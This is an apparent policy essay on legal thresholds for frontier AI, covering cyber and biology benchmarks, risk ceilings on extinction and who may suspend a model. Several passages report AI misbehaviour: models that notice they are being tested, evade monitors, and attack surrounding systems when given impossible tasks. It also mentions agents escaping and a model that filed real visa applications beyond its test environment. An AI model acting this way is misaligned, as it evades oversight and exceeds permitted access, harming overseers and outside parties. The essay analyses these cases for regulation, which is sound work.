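Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anterola and colleagues rejected one popular cyber benchmark because models already scored about 93%. No model completed the 32-step network before 2026, and by December the two Astra models had beaten the institute's hardest network.

A saturated test can still mark a legal threshold. If a law requires safeguards for every model that can take over a company network, and every new frontier model can do so, then they all need safeguards. The test no longer ranks the models, but it still identifies a danger. Saturation becomes a problem when the law needs a higher line, for example to separate a model that can attack one company from a model that can disable a country's power supply. Somebody then has to build a harder test before models reach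 that level.

A high score can also be misleading if the answers were in the training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it used two previously unknown flaws. A statute that named the original benchmark would have kept the less reliable test in force until the legislature amended the law.

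A benchmark's name may not identify a single test. Anterola and colleagues cite a top score of about 20%, published in 2025, on the full set of 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, which uses real software flaws. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset of the tasks, with its own software around the model. The two scores therefore differ in the model, the tasks and the software used. A law that set a pass mark of 50% on CyberGym would have to specify the tasks and the software, just as car emissions rules specify the fuel, speed and temperature for each test.

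### Biology is harder to test

Testers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let it help someone release a pathogen, so they have to test parts of that process and infer the rest. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Most existing tests cover planning and some of the laboratory knowledge. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with preparing or delivering a weapon, which both depend heavily on practical skill and equipment.

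A simplified example shows why the missing stages matter. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of planning an attack correctly from 20% to 80%, while the chance of completing all the practical work stays at 1%:

without the model: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002

with the model: 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008

A test of planning would show a large improvement, but the attack would still fail more than 99% of the time. Its chance of success would have quadrupled, though, and a regulator would want to know that if the attack could kill millions. The regulator could not tell from the planning score alone whether the overall chance was 0.8% or 8%.

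The most direct evidence is a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result is in tension with the companies' own precautionary decisions. Anthropic had provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as crossing its lower biology threshold in May 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice create a biological threat. If a statute had required proof that a model helps novices in the laboratory, the trial would have been a good defence.

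But the trial does not show that models are harmless. Suppose only 5% of novices could finish the tasks unaided, and AI doubled that to 10%. In two groups of about 76 people, roughly four would finish without AI and eight with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. A trial of this size could miss a doubling of the risk. It also tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released better ones by the time it appeared in February 2026. If regulators waited for a trial of every new model, the results would always arrive after newer models had been released.

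The higher biology threshold is as hard to word as it is to test. Until May 2026, a model met the threshold in Anthropic's policy if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In April, the company acknowledged that many models already gave significant help if the phrase was read literally. It considered that reading a poor guide to the danger it had in mind and said it would probably change the text. Under the wording adopted in May, a model meets the threshold if it can replace the rare specialists such a team would need.

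After the revision, Anthropic judged that its next major model, Mythos 5, was below the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The model would very likely have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic may well have been right that the old wording was a bad proxy, and it had announced that it intended to change the wording before it released the model. But a legislature would be reluctant to let a company redefine a legal limit shortly before one of its products reached it.

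Anthropic still blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, the public version of the same model. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the higher threshold. An outside review by MCNAIR noted that this conclusion depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations, which are slow to repeat for each new model.

In November, Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below the line. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models in detail, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that capability tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

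### Regulators already rely on imperfect tests

The law usually accepts imperfect tests. American regulators require the maker of a large airliner to show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits, though the volunteers in these demonstrations face no fire and know they are safe. In England and Wales, it is an offence to drive with more than 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, whether or not the alcohol has affected the person's driving. Parliament made this proxy for impairment part of the offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a particular driver was dangerous.

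A legislature could do the same with AI by requiring stronger safeguards for any model that completes a specified cyber test. A court would not have to decide whether that model would cause a disaster. The developer would know the rule in advance, and an independent laboratory could repeat the test. A capability threshold can therefore be enforceable even when the real harm is uncertain.

But regulators can check these older tests against real outcomes. Decades of road accidents show that drivers with more alcohol in their blood crash more often, and investigators can compare evacuation tests with real evacuations. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the incident reports companies must file under SB 53 and the AI Act could eventually provide similar evidence for cyberattacks. Reports of smaller incidents could show whether models that do well on the tests also cause more damage, but not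 which score makes human extinction likely.

Regulators have also dealt with products that behave differently under test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and to pollute far more on the road. The EU responded by adding tests in real traffic. AI models now often suspect that they are being tested, although nobody programmed them to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation.

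A law could deal with some of this uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof to developers. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because the company could not rule this out. A statute could turn that practice into a rebuttable presumption, like the EU's presumption about training compute. Once a model reached a set score on a screening test, its developer would have to apply the safeguards unless it proved that the model lacked the dangerous ability. A weak test would then no longer work in the developer's favour. But proving that a model lacks an ability gets harder as models improve, so the presumption might eventually cover every frontier model, including some that pose little danger.

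### Could one benchmark stand for loss of human control?

Losing control of AI could itself be an existential catastrophe, while cyberattacks and biological weapons are ways of causing a catastrophe. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require developers to test for loss of control, alongside biological weapons and offensive cyber operations. No company has yet found a single test that can assess the risk of losing control on its own.

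OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure them. It sets no threshold for an AI system's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, because OpenAI does not think its account of how this could cause severe harm is mature enough. The company classes the ability as a subject for research instead.

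The EU's Code has pushed OpenAI further. The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains three tiers for loss of control, though the company calls them exploratory except where they concern AI improving itself. In the top tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading human control. Testers can look for this failure of detection by telling a model to evade a monitor and checking how often the monitor notices, because they then know what the model is trying to do. This measures whether a model could escape control, but not whether it would try to without being asked.

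To study what models do unprompted, OpenAI built traps based on the Hugging Face breach. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra never did. The comparison is useful, but even a perfect record leaves room for a serious problem. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, the usual statistical rule allows a true failure rate of up to about

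3 ÷ 300 = 1%

A company that ran the model a million times a day could then see up to 10,000 failures a day, even if the model behaved as it had in the tests.

Google DeepMind uses a lower, more cautious threshold. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A regulator could use this threshold to decide which models need close monitoring. It would be far too broad as the basis for a ban, because a company may be unable to rule out the risk simply for lack of investigation.

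Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how a model is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly affects the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model could therefore cross the threshold when the company lets it manage the training of its successor, even if its benchmark scores stay the same.

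This fits the idea that loss of control is a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to supervise them. A benchmark for the model measures only what the system can do. A law could require tests of the model's ability to evade monitors, its behaviour when it has a chance to break rules, and the strength of the developer's controls. But combining the results into one meaningful score would require deciding how much good behaviour makes up for a weak monitor.

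Even a well-chosen set of tests would miss gradual disempowerment, because each model might be obedient, easy to monitor and unable to harm anyone. To detect it, officials would have to examine institutions as well as models, for example by checking which decisions people could still take back.

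## Can the law set a maximum probability of catastrophe?

A capability test shows what a model can do, but somebody still has to judge how likely that ability is to cause a disaster. A legislature could regulate the risk itself instead of a proxy such as capability. It would set a risk threshold, which is a maximum acceptable probability or expected amount of harm. For example, a law might forbid the release of any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction within a year. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear power and workplace chemicals have worked with probabilities for decades.

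### Limits that regulators already use

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, operators must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

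Under one of the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Americans then had roughly a one-in-2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allowed an added risk of about one in two million. Koessler and colleagues explain that the Commission uses its goals to judge whether the industry needs new general requirements. It does not make each operator prove that its plant meets the figure. Operators must instead obey the general requirements, which concern things an inspector can check, such as pumps and emergency procedures.

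The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, on the assumption that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe. The Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) (the Benzene case). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that the agency first had to show a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

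Stevens let the agency choose a threshold between those two figures, which differ by a factor of a million, and said that his test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". The figures are closer than they look, because one is the risk from a single drink and the other is the risk from a habit. Somebody who drinks eight glasses of water a day for 70 years has about 200,000 drinks, so a risk of one in a billion per drink would add up to about one in 5,000. A legal limit on probability means little unless it also states the period or amount of exposure.

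The agency restored the stricter benzene limit in 1987. This time it estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that the new limit would reduce this to about 10.

### Why those numbers work

The agency could make that estimate because benzene had already killed people. Researchers had followed workers at factories in Ohio, estimated how much benzene they had breathed, and counted the deaths from leukaemia.

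Nuclear and aviation engineers can't wait for that many disasters, so they build their estimates from smaller failures. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident down into events such as a failed component or an operator's mistake, gave each a probability, and combined them. Suppose an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 1,000 flights. The chance of losing all three on the same flight is

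0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. Nobody has to watch a billion flights, because engineers can measure how often each system fails.

The method goes wrong if the failures are not independent. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. More than 100 people died in the crash landing. Investigators found the cause, and regulators required changes to the aircraft. Nuclear regulators can also compare their estimates with experience. The world's power reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years, roughly, and five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation, which is worse than the American benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years.

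These industries therefore have data on failures, a good understanding of how accidents happen, and enough repeated events to reveal mistakes. Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard methods assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. They think this assumption fits frontier AI poorly, because the systems are general-purpose and work in open-ended settings. Extinction can happen only once, so repeated events could not correct a bad estimate of its probability.

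### Using a probability to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI accept that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. Their main proposal resembles the American approach to nuclear safety. A regulator or company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map the ways a model could cause harm, and work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed the risk limit. That level would become the capability threshold.

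Suppose a regulator will accept a 0.1% yearly chance that an AI-assisted attack kills 1,000 people. Experts judge that the risk stays below this limit if models can only explain the relevant science, but would rise to 0.3% if models could also correct a novice's laboratory mistakes. The regulator would require stronger safeguards for models that can correct such mistakes. Developers would test for that ability and would not have to estimate the probability of an attack themselves.

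A numerical limit on risk lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently by expressing them in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, a company might tolerate ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without realising it. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after it has spent billions on a model.

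A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different outside assessor, so that nobody estimates the total. This would make the result harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't help if all the assessors lacked the same evidence.

Such a limit would also be difficult to draft. A limit that covers harm within 12 months would miss a weapon that takes three years to build. If the law counts only the risk a model adds to what rival models already create, every company can blame its competitors. Other industries also have no standard level of risk to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability is one in a million under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but one in 100 billion under a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations.

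Koessler and colleagues also see a more direct use for risk thresholds, where exceeding one would have mild consequences. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to tell its board or the regulator, or run more tests. A court could enforce such a duty even if the estimate was rough, since it would only have to check what the company had calculated and whom it had told.

### Attempts, success and harm

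In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to put this approach into practice. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from a simple formula:

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They apply it to ten kinds of cybercrime. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add another 10%. They assume that 60% of the added attempts succeed, at a cost of $4 million each:

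5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten kinds of crime, the estimated added harm is $67.9 billion a year. Giving access only to vetted users would reduce that to $0.32 billion. To bring the harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that many of these inputs are weak. They take the 60% from Mythos Preview's results on a simulated company network, but another calculation in the paper gives an equivalent figure of 8.4%. They chose the numbers of attempts so that total cybercrime without AI would equal $500 billion a year, but the true total could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also assumed the figures for how well vetting works. Even with the lowest total, public release would still add $13.6 billion a year.

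More seriously, the formula barely distinguishes the models that worry experts from earlier ones. For a model that never managed to take over the simulated network, it still gives a total of about $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes. Models would have exceeded a $1 billion limit long before they could break into a company unaided. The formula also adds up many small crimes, whereas the $1 billion in California's law has to come from a single incident.

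Anterola and colleagues don't base their legal trigger, the simulated takeover, on the dollar figure, and they say the trigger would stand even if the harm estimates changed. Their calculation is more useful for comparing public release with restricted access than for deciding which models are dangerous.

For biology, they conclude that there is too little evidence to set any number. Security researchers can count cyberattacks and measure the losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no usable data for any of the three quantities in the formula. Experts can estimate each one, but nobody can check the estimates against real attacks. The arithmetic is also uncertain, because some stages of an attack can succeed by more than one route. If a stage has two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, its chance of success is 19%, so counting only one route gives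 too low a figure.

Trials of how much AI helps experts have been inconclusive. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on laboratory protocols by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. It judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

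Anterola and colleagues describe what a future biology threshold might look like. A model could cross it by doubling the estimated chance of a successful attack, if the improvement came in the stages that are hardest today. But a doubling from one in a billion to two in a billion matters far less than a doubling from 1% to 2%. Koessler and colleagues warn against relative measures for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A legislature that adopted the doubling test would still need an estimate of the original risk.

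### A speed limit for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on how fast a company's models improve. They do not estimate the harm such research could cause, because nothing like it has happened before. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times faster than an earlier trend for at least three months, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks.

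They work through the case of Mythos Preview. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than a model the company had released 134 days earlier. Anthropic's models had previously taken 357 days to gain 16 points:

recent pace: 16 ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

earlier pace: 16 ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7

Mythos Preview was therefore well below the threshold. Any outsider with the scores and release dates can repeat this calculation, which makes this threshold much easier to enforce than one based on an estimate of harm.

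However, the test can miss smaller speedups that last longer. Anterola and colleagues chose a fivefold speedup for three months partly because it produces as much extra progress as doubling the pace for a year, which is how they read Anthropic's threshold. Both give 12 extra months of progress at the old rate. But a company that worked at 2.7 times the old rate for a year would gain about 20 extra months without reaching the fivefold limit. A legislature could fix this by limiting the total extra progress over a year as well as the peak speed.

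Faster research could make a loss of human control more likely, so this test is more closely related to existential risk than the dollar figures for cybercrime are, but it does not specify a probability of catastrophe. A dangerous model could pass it, and a model could fail because researchers had found a harmless way to improve benchmark scores.

### A ceiling on extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a ceiling in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He compared this with the background risk from asteroids. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets in *The Precipice* works out to about the same annual rate.

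Russell also gave a range for the limit on extinction risk, from one in 100 million to one in a billion, in a press article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He argued that people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, and that the limit for extinction must be lower. His starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage, but extinction is so much worse than a meltdown that a looser starting point could still justify a very low ceiling.

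Expected deaths show how low it might have to be. With eight billion people alive, the extinction probability that equals 50 expected deaths is

50 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000006

or about six in a billion. The state laws that mention 50 casualties don't use expected deaths, so this is not a limit that any of them contains. But a legislature that wanted to treat a small chance of extinction like a certain accident with 50 deaths would arrive at this figure. Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million is slightly looser, since it allows 80 expected deaths a year.

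Published estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. The press article reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, Musk at 20% and Google's Sundar Pichai at 10%. These figures may include disasters that fall short of extinction. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute asked specifically about extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

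Some people close to the technology refuse to put a number on the risk. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that it is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Her answer is honest, but a regulator couldn't use it, because it covers any probability from one in a trillion to one in four and higher.

The lowest numerical estimate, 0.38%, is about 600,000 times higher than the limit of six in a billion. That estimate covers all AI until 2100, so a developer could fairly object that its own model accounts for only a small part of the risk. But if a thousand models shared the risk equally, each model's share would still be about 600 times the limit.

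All of these estimates exceed a ceiling this low, so no one would have to decide which forecaster is right. The ceiling would in effect ban each frontier model until its developer could prove it safe. Russell may welcome that, since he signed a public letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. But a legislature that wants a ban could write one without the number. If it instead set a ceiling of 1% for all AI development, the superforecasters' estimate would be below the ceiling and the experts' above it, so the law's effect would depend on whom the regulator believed.

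A developer could not prove compliance by testing, because by the usual statistical rule it would need about 480 million independent trials without an extinction to show that the probability was below six in a billion. The developer would instead have to argue that its model was safe, and the chance of a mistake in that argument would almost certainly be greater than six in a billion.

### Would a court accept the estimate?

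The Musk case came close to testing this. OpenAI tried to exclude Russell's evidence, arguing that his opinions were personal views without an adequate scientific basis, according to Local News Matters. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably let him testify. But in April 2026 she barred him from discussing extinction, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports. She explained that the lawsuit concerned an alleged breach of a charitable trust, not the safety of AI. She added that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity.

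If prosecutors had to prove in court how likely a model was to cause human extinction, the rules of evidence would require an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Nobody can answer those questions for a forecast of human extinction. An agency that writes a regulation has more freedom. Under the leading opinion in the Benzene case, it may use cautious assumptions that risk too much protection rather than too little, as long as reputable scientific thought supports those assumptions. An extinction estimate would therefore be more useful as one of an agency's reasons for a general rule than as a fact that prosecutors had to prove about a particular model.

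### Weighing benefits against extinction

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed private assessors would apply this standard to the largest developers' models, including those used only internally.

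American drug regulators make a similar comparison when they approve a medicine, and they don't need a formula. But they have results from clinical trials, and patients who take the drug accept its risks in the hope of benefiting. There are no trials for extinction, and people who never use AI would bear the same risk as everyone else.

An assessor could still try to do the calculation. US agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. Suppose a model would bring $1 trillion in benefits. The extinction probability at which the expected loss of life equals those benefits is

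$1 trillion ÷ (8 billion × $13 million) ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. The standard would allow the release of a model with a slightly lower chance of killing everyone, even though this would mean almost 80,000 expected deaths. If the developer persuaded the assessor that the benefits were $10 trillion, the permitted risk would be ten times higher.

The $13 million figure is also a poor fit for extinction risk. Economists derive it from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death, so it doesn't measure the value of a whole population's survival. And extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits being weighed against the risk.

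The result depends even more on whether future people count. Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth if humanity survives. If an assessor valued their lives as much as those of people alive today, the permitted probability would fall from one in 100,000 to about eight in a trillion. The bill counts only casualties and property damage, so an assessor would probably exclude people who would never be born.

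The standard makes more sense for smaller disasters. An assessor can reasonably compare a model's usefulness with the chance that it helps someone cause a billion-dollar cyberattack, because companies and insurers already estimate losses of that size. But the definition still doesn't require a developer to take a cheap precaution once the benefits outweigh the risk. Congress could add a duty like the one in British nuclear safety, to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Assessors could often apply this duty by comparing a developer's safeguards with the best available ones, without estimating the probability of extinction.

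### Pascal's mugging

James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, thinks cost-benefit analysis can mislead when one outcome is the end of humanity. In *Rules for Robots*, he calls the problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment by Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but if the promised reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Similarly, a remote chance of extinction can seem to justify any regulation at any cost.

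Broughel would instead require regulators to show empirically that the problem exists and that their solution would work. This argument is strong against a law that reacts to six chances in a billion, but weaker against people who believe the risk is 3% or 10%, since those are not remote chances. Broughel could reply that such figures are guesses, but he accepts strict controls where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, as with software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He also expected early signs of trouble before any AI catastrophe, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is arguably such a sign.

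Broughel prefers resilience, by which he means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with dangers as they appear. He lists eight combinations of risk and policy cost, and finds resilience clearly better in four and prevention clearly better in none. But this count leaves out how likely each combination is and how much is at stake in it. Resilience also depends on someone surviving to recover. Broughel's best reply is that prevention can increase existential risk if it slows careful developers and leaves AI development to reckless ones.

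In *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), the law professor John McGinnis similarly argues that regulators can't tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the threat is neither imminent nor probable. He also argues that national rules could help rogue states, and that inspectors could not verify compliance with an international ban on research. He proposes subsidising safe AI instead. His point about verification still applies to plans such as MIRI's, which would ban some research. But AI has advanced so far since 2022 that his claim about imminence needs a new defence. His claim that the threat is not probable is also an estimate, based on no better data than Russell's.

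### Acting without a number

A government might have a duty to act even if nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life together with the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay could have irreversible consequences. They accept that scientists don't agree on the probability, but consider it enough that the risk is generally thought to be above zero and the possible harm is so great.

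The legal basis is open to dispute. In a 1998 case about hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was a general principle of international law. Broughel also repeats the common objection that the principle is incoherent because precautions carry risks too. He cites golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which regulation may have delayed by up to ten years, causing many deaths.

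Druzin and colleagues could answer that a society can recover from a delay, even though people die in the meantime, but not from extinction. This is a good reason to give extinction special weight, but it isn't enough to determine whether a government should require tests, limit computation or ban a model. A duty that begins whenever the risk is above zero would also cover almost any powerful technology, so courts would need a way to separate serious threats from imaginary ones.

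European courts have set a threshold for acting on an uncertain risk without using a probability. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because officials feared that it would make human infections harder to treat. The manufacturer argued that nobody had proved the danger. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld the ban. It held that the EU could act before scientists had established the risk, but not on "mere conjecture".

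An AI regulator could probably meet that test for cyberattacks, because independent testers have watched models break into simulated networks. Its evidence on human disempowerment would be experiments in which models evade monitors, a few real incidents, and arguments about what more capable systems might do. A court would have to decide whether that amounted to more than conjecture.

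## Who decides that a model has crossed the line?

A developer, a hired evaluator, a regulator or a minister would probably decide whether to stop a model before a court considered the evidence against it. Each of them would have to judge whether that evidence went beyond conjecture, and their judgement would depend partly on what they knew and what they stood to lose.

### What each decider knows and wants

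The developer knows the most about its model, because it has the training records, the test results and the logs of what the model has done. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which the US government learnt of a problem from the company that caused it. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. A White House task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. However, the developer also has the most to lose if somebody finds its model too dangerous to use.

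An outside evaluator has no model to sell, but it sees only what the developer shows it and may want the developer to hire it again. OpenAI has proposed a system in which the evaluator can't block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what this system would need, including the assessors, does not exist yet.

There is good evidence that the way evaluators are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a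 central fund and checked their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Anthropic's June policy framework warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested a similar approach for AI, in which government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

A regulator can compare several developers and has no financial interest in any of them, but it must compete with them for specialists. A minister can add secret intelligence to the regulator's advice and can usually overrule it, but also has political reasons to act or do nothing. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A Commerce Secretary under him might hesitate to declare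 that a model posed such a danger. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the current Secretary's family influenced his decisions on chip exports.

Federal judges have lifetime appointments and no stake in the result. But they can't run tests, and they know only what the two sides tell them. A higher court can reverse their decisions, though an appeal takes time.

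### A withdrawal without a threshold

In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models without a published threshold. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

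The department used its power over exports. American law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relied on Anthropic's description, which said the order cited "national security authorities". On 18 June, House members from both parties asked the administration why it had acted and whether rival companies should expect the same treatment. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had given no official explanation. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

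Like a speed limit, the order had a decider and a consequence, but it lacked a speed limit's published measure, value and method. Another developer could not have used it to work out whether its own model would face a similar order.

The government may have had good reasons to act without explanation, since it could move within hours and an explanation might have revealed a weakness to attackers. But officials can publish the general test they apply while keeping the details of one case secret. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a model already in use, including the capabilities that trigger a review and the required severity. Congress should then write the criteria into law.

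Anthropic had more reason than most companies to suspect a political motive. The administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and the company responded with two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action, while an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, according to MeriTalk. Courts can therefore block this kind of decision, but a company can't be sure they will.

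### The FRONTIER Act: suspend first, argue later

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Commerce Secretary an explicit power to stop a model. The procedure has five steps:

1. A licensed verifier, which the largest developers must hire, concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
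2. The Secretary issues a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides that there is no time.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
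4. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

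Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless it provides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its output, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

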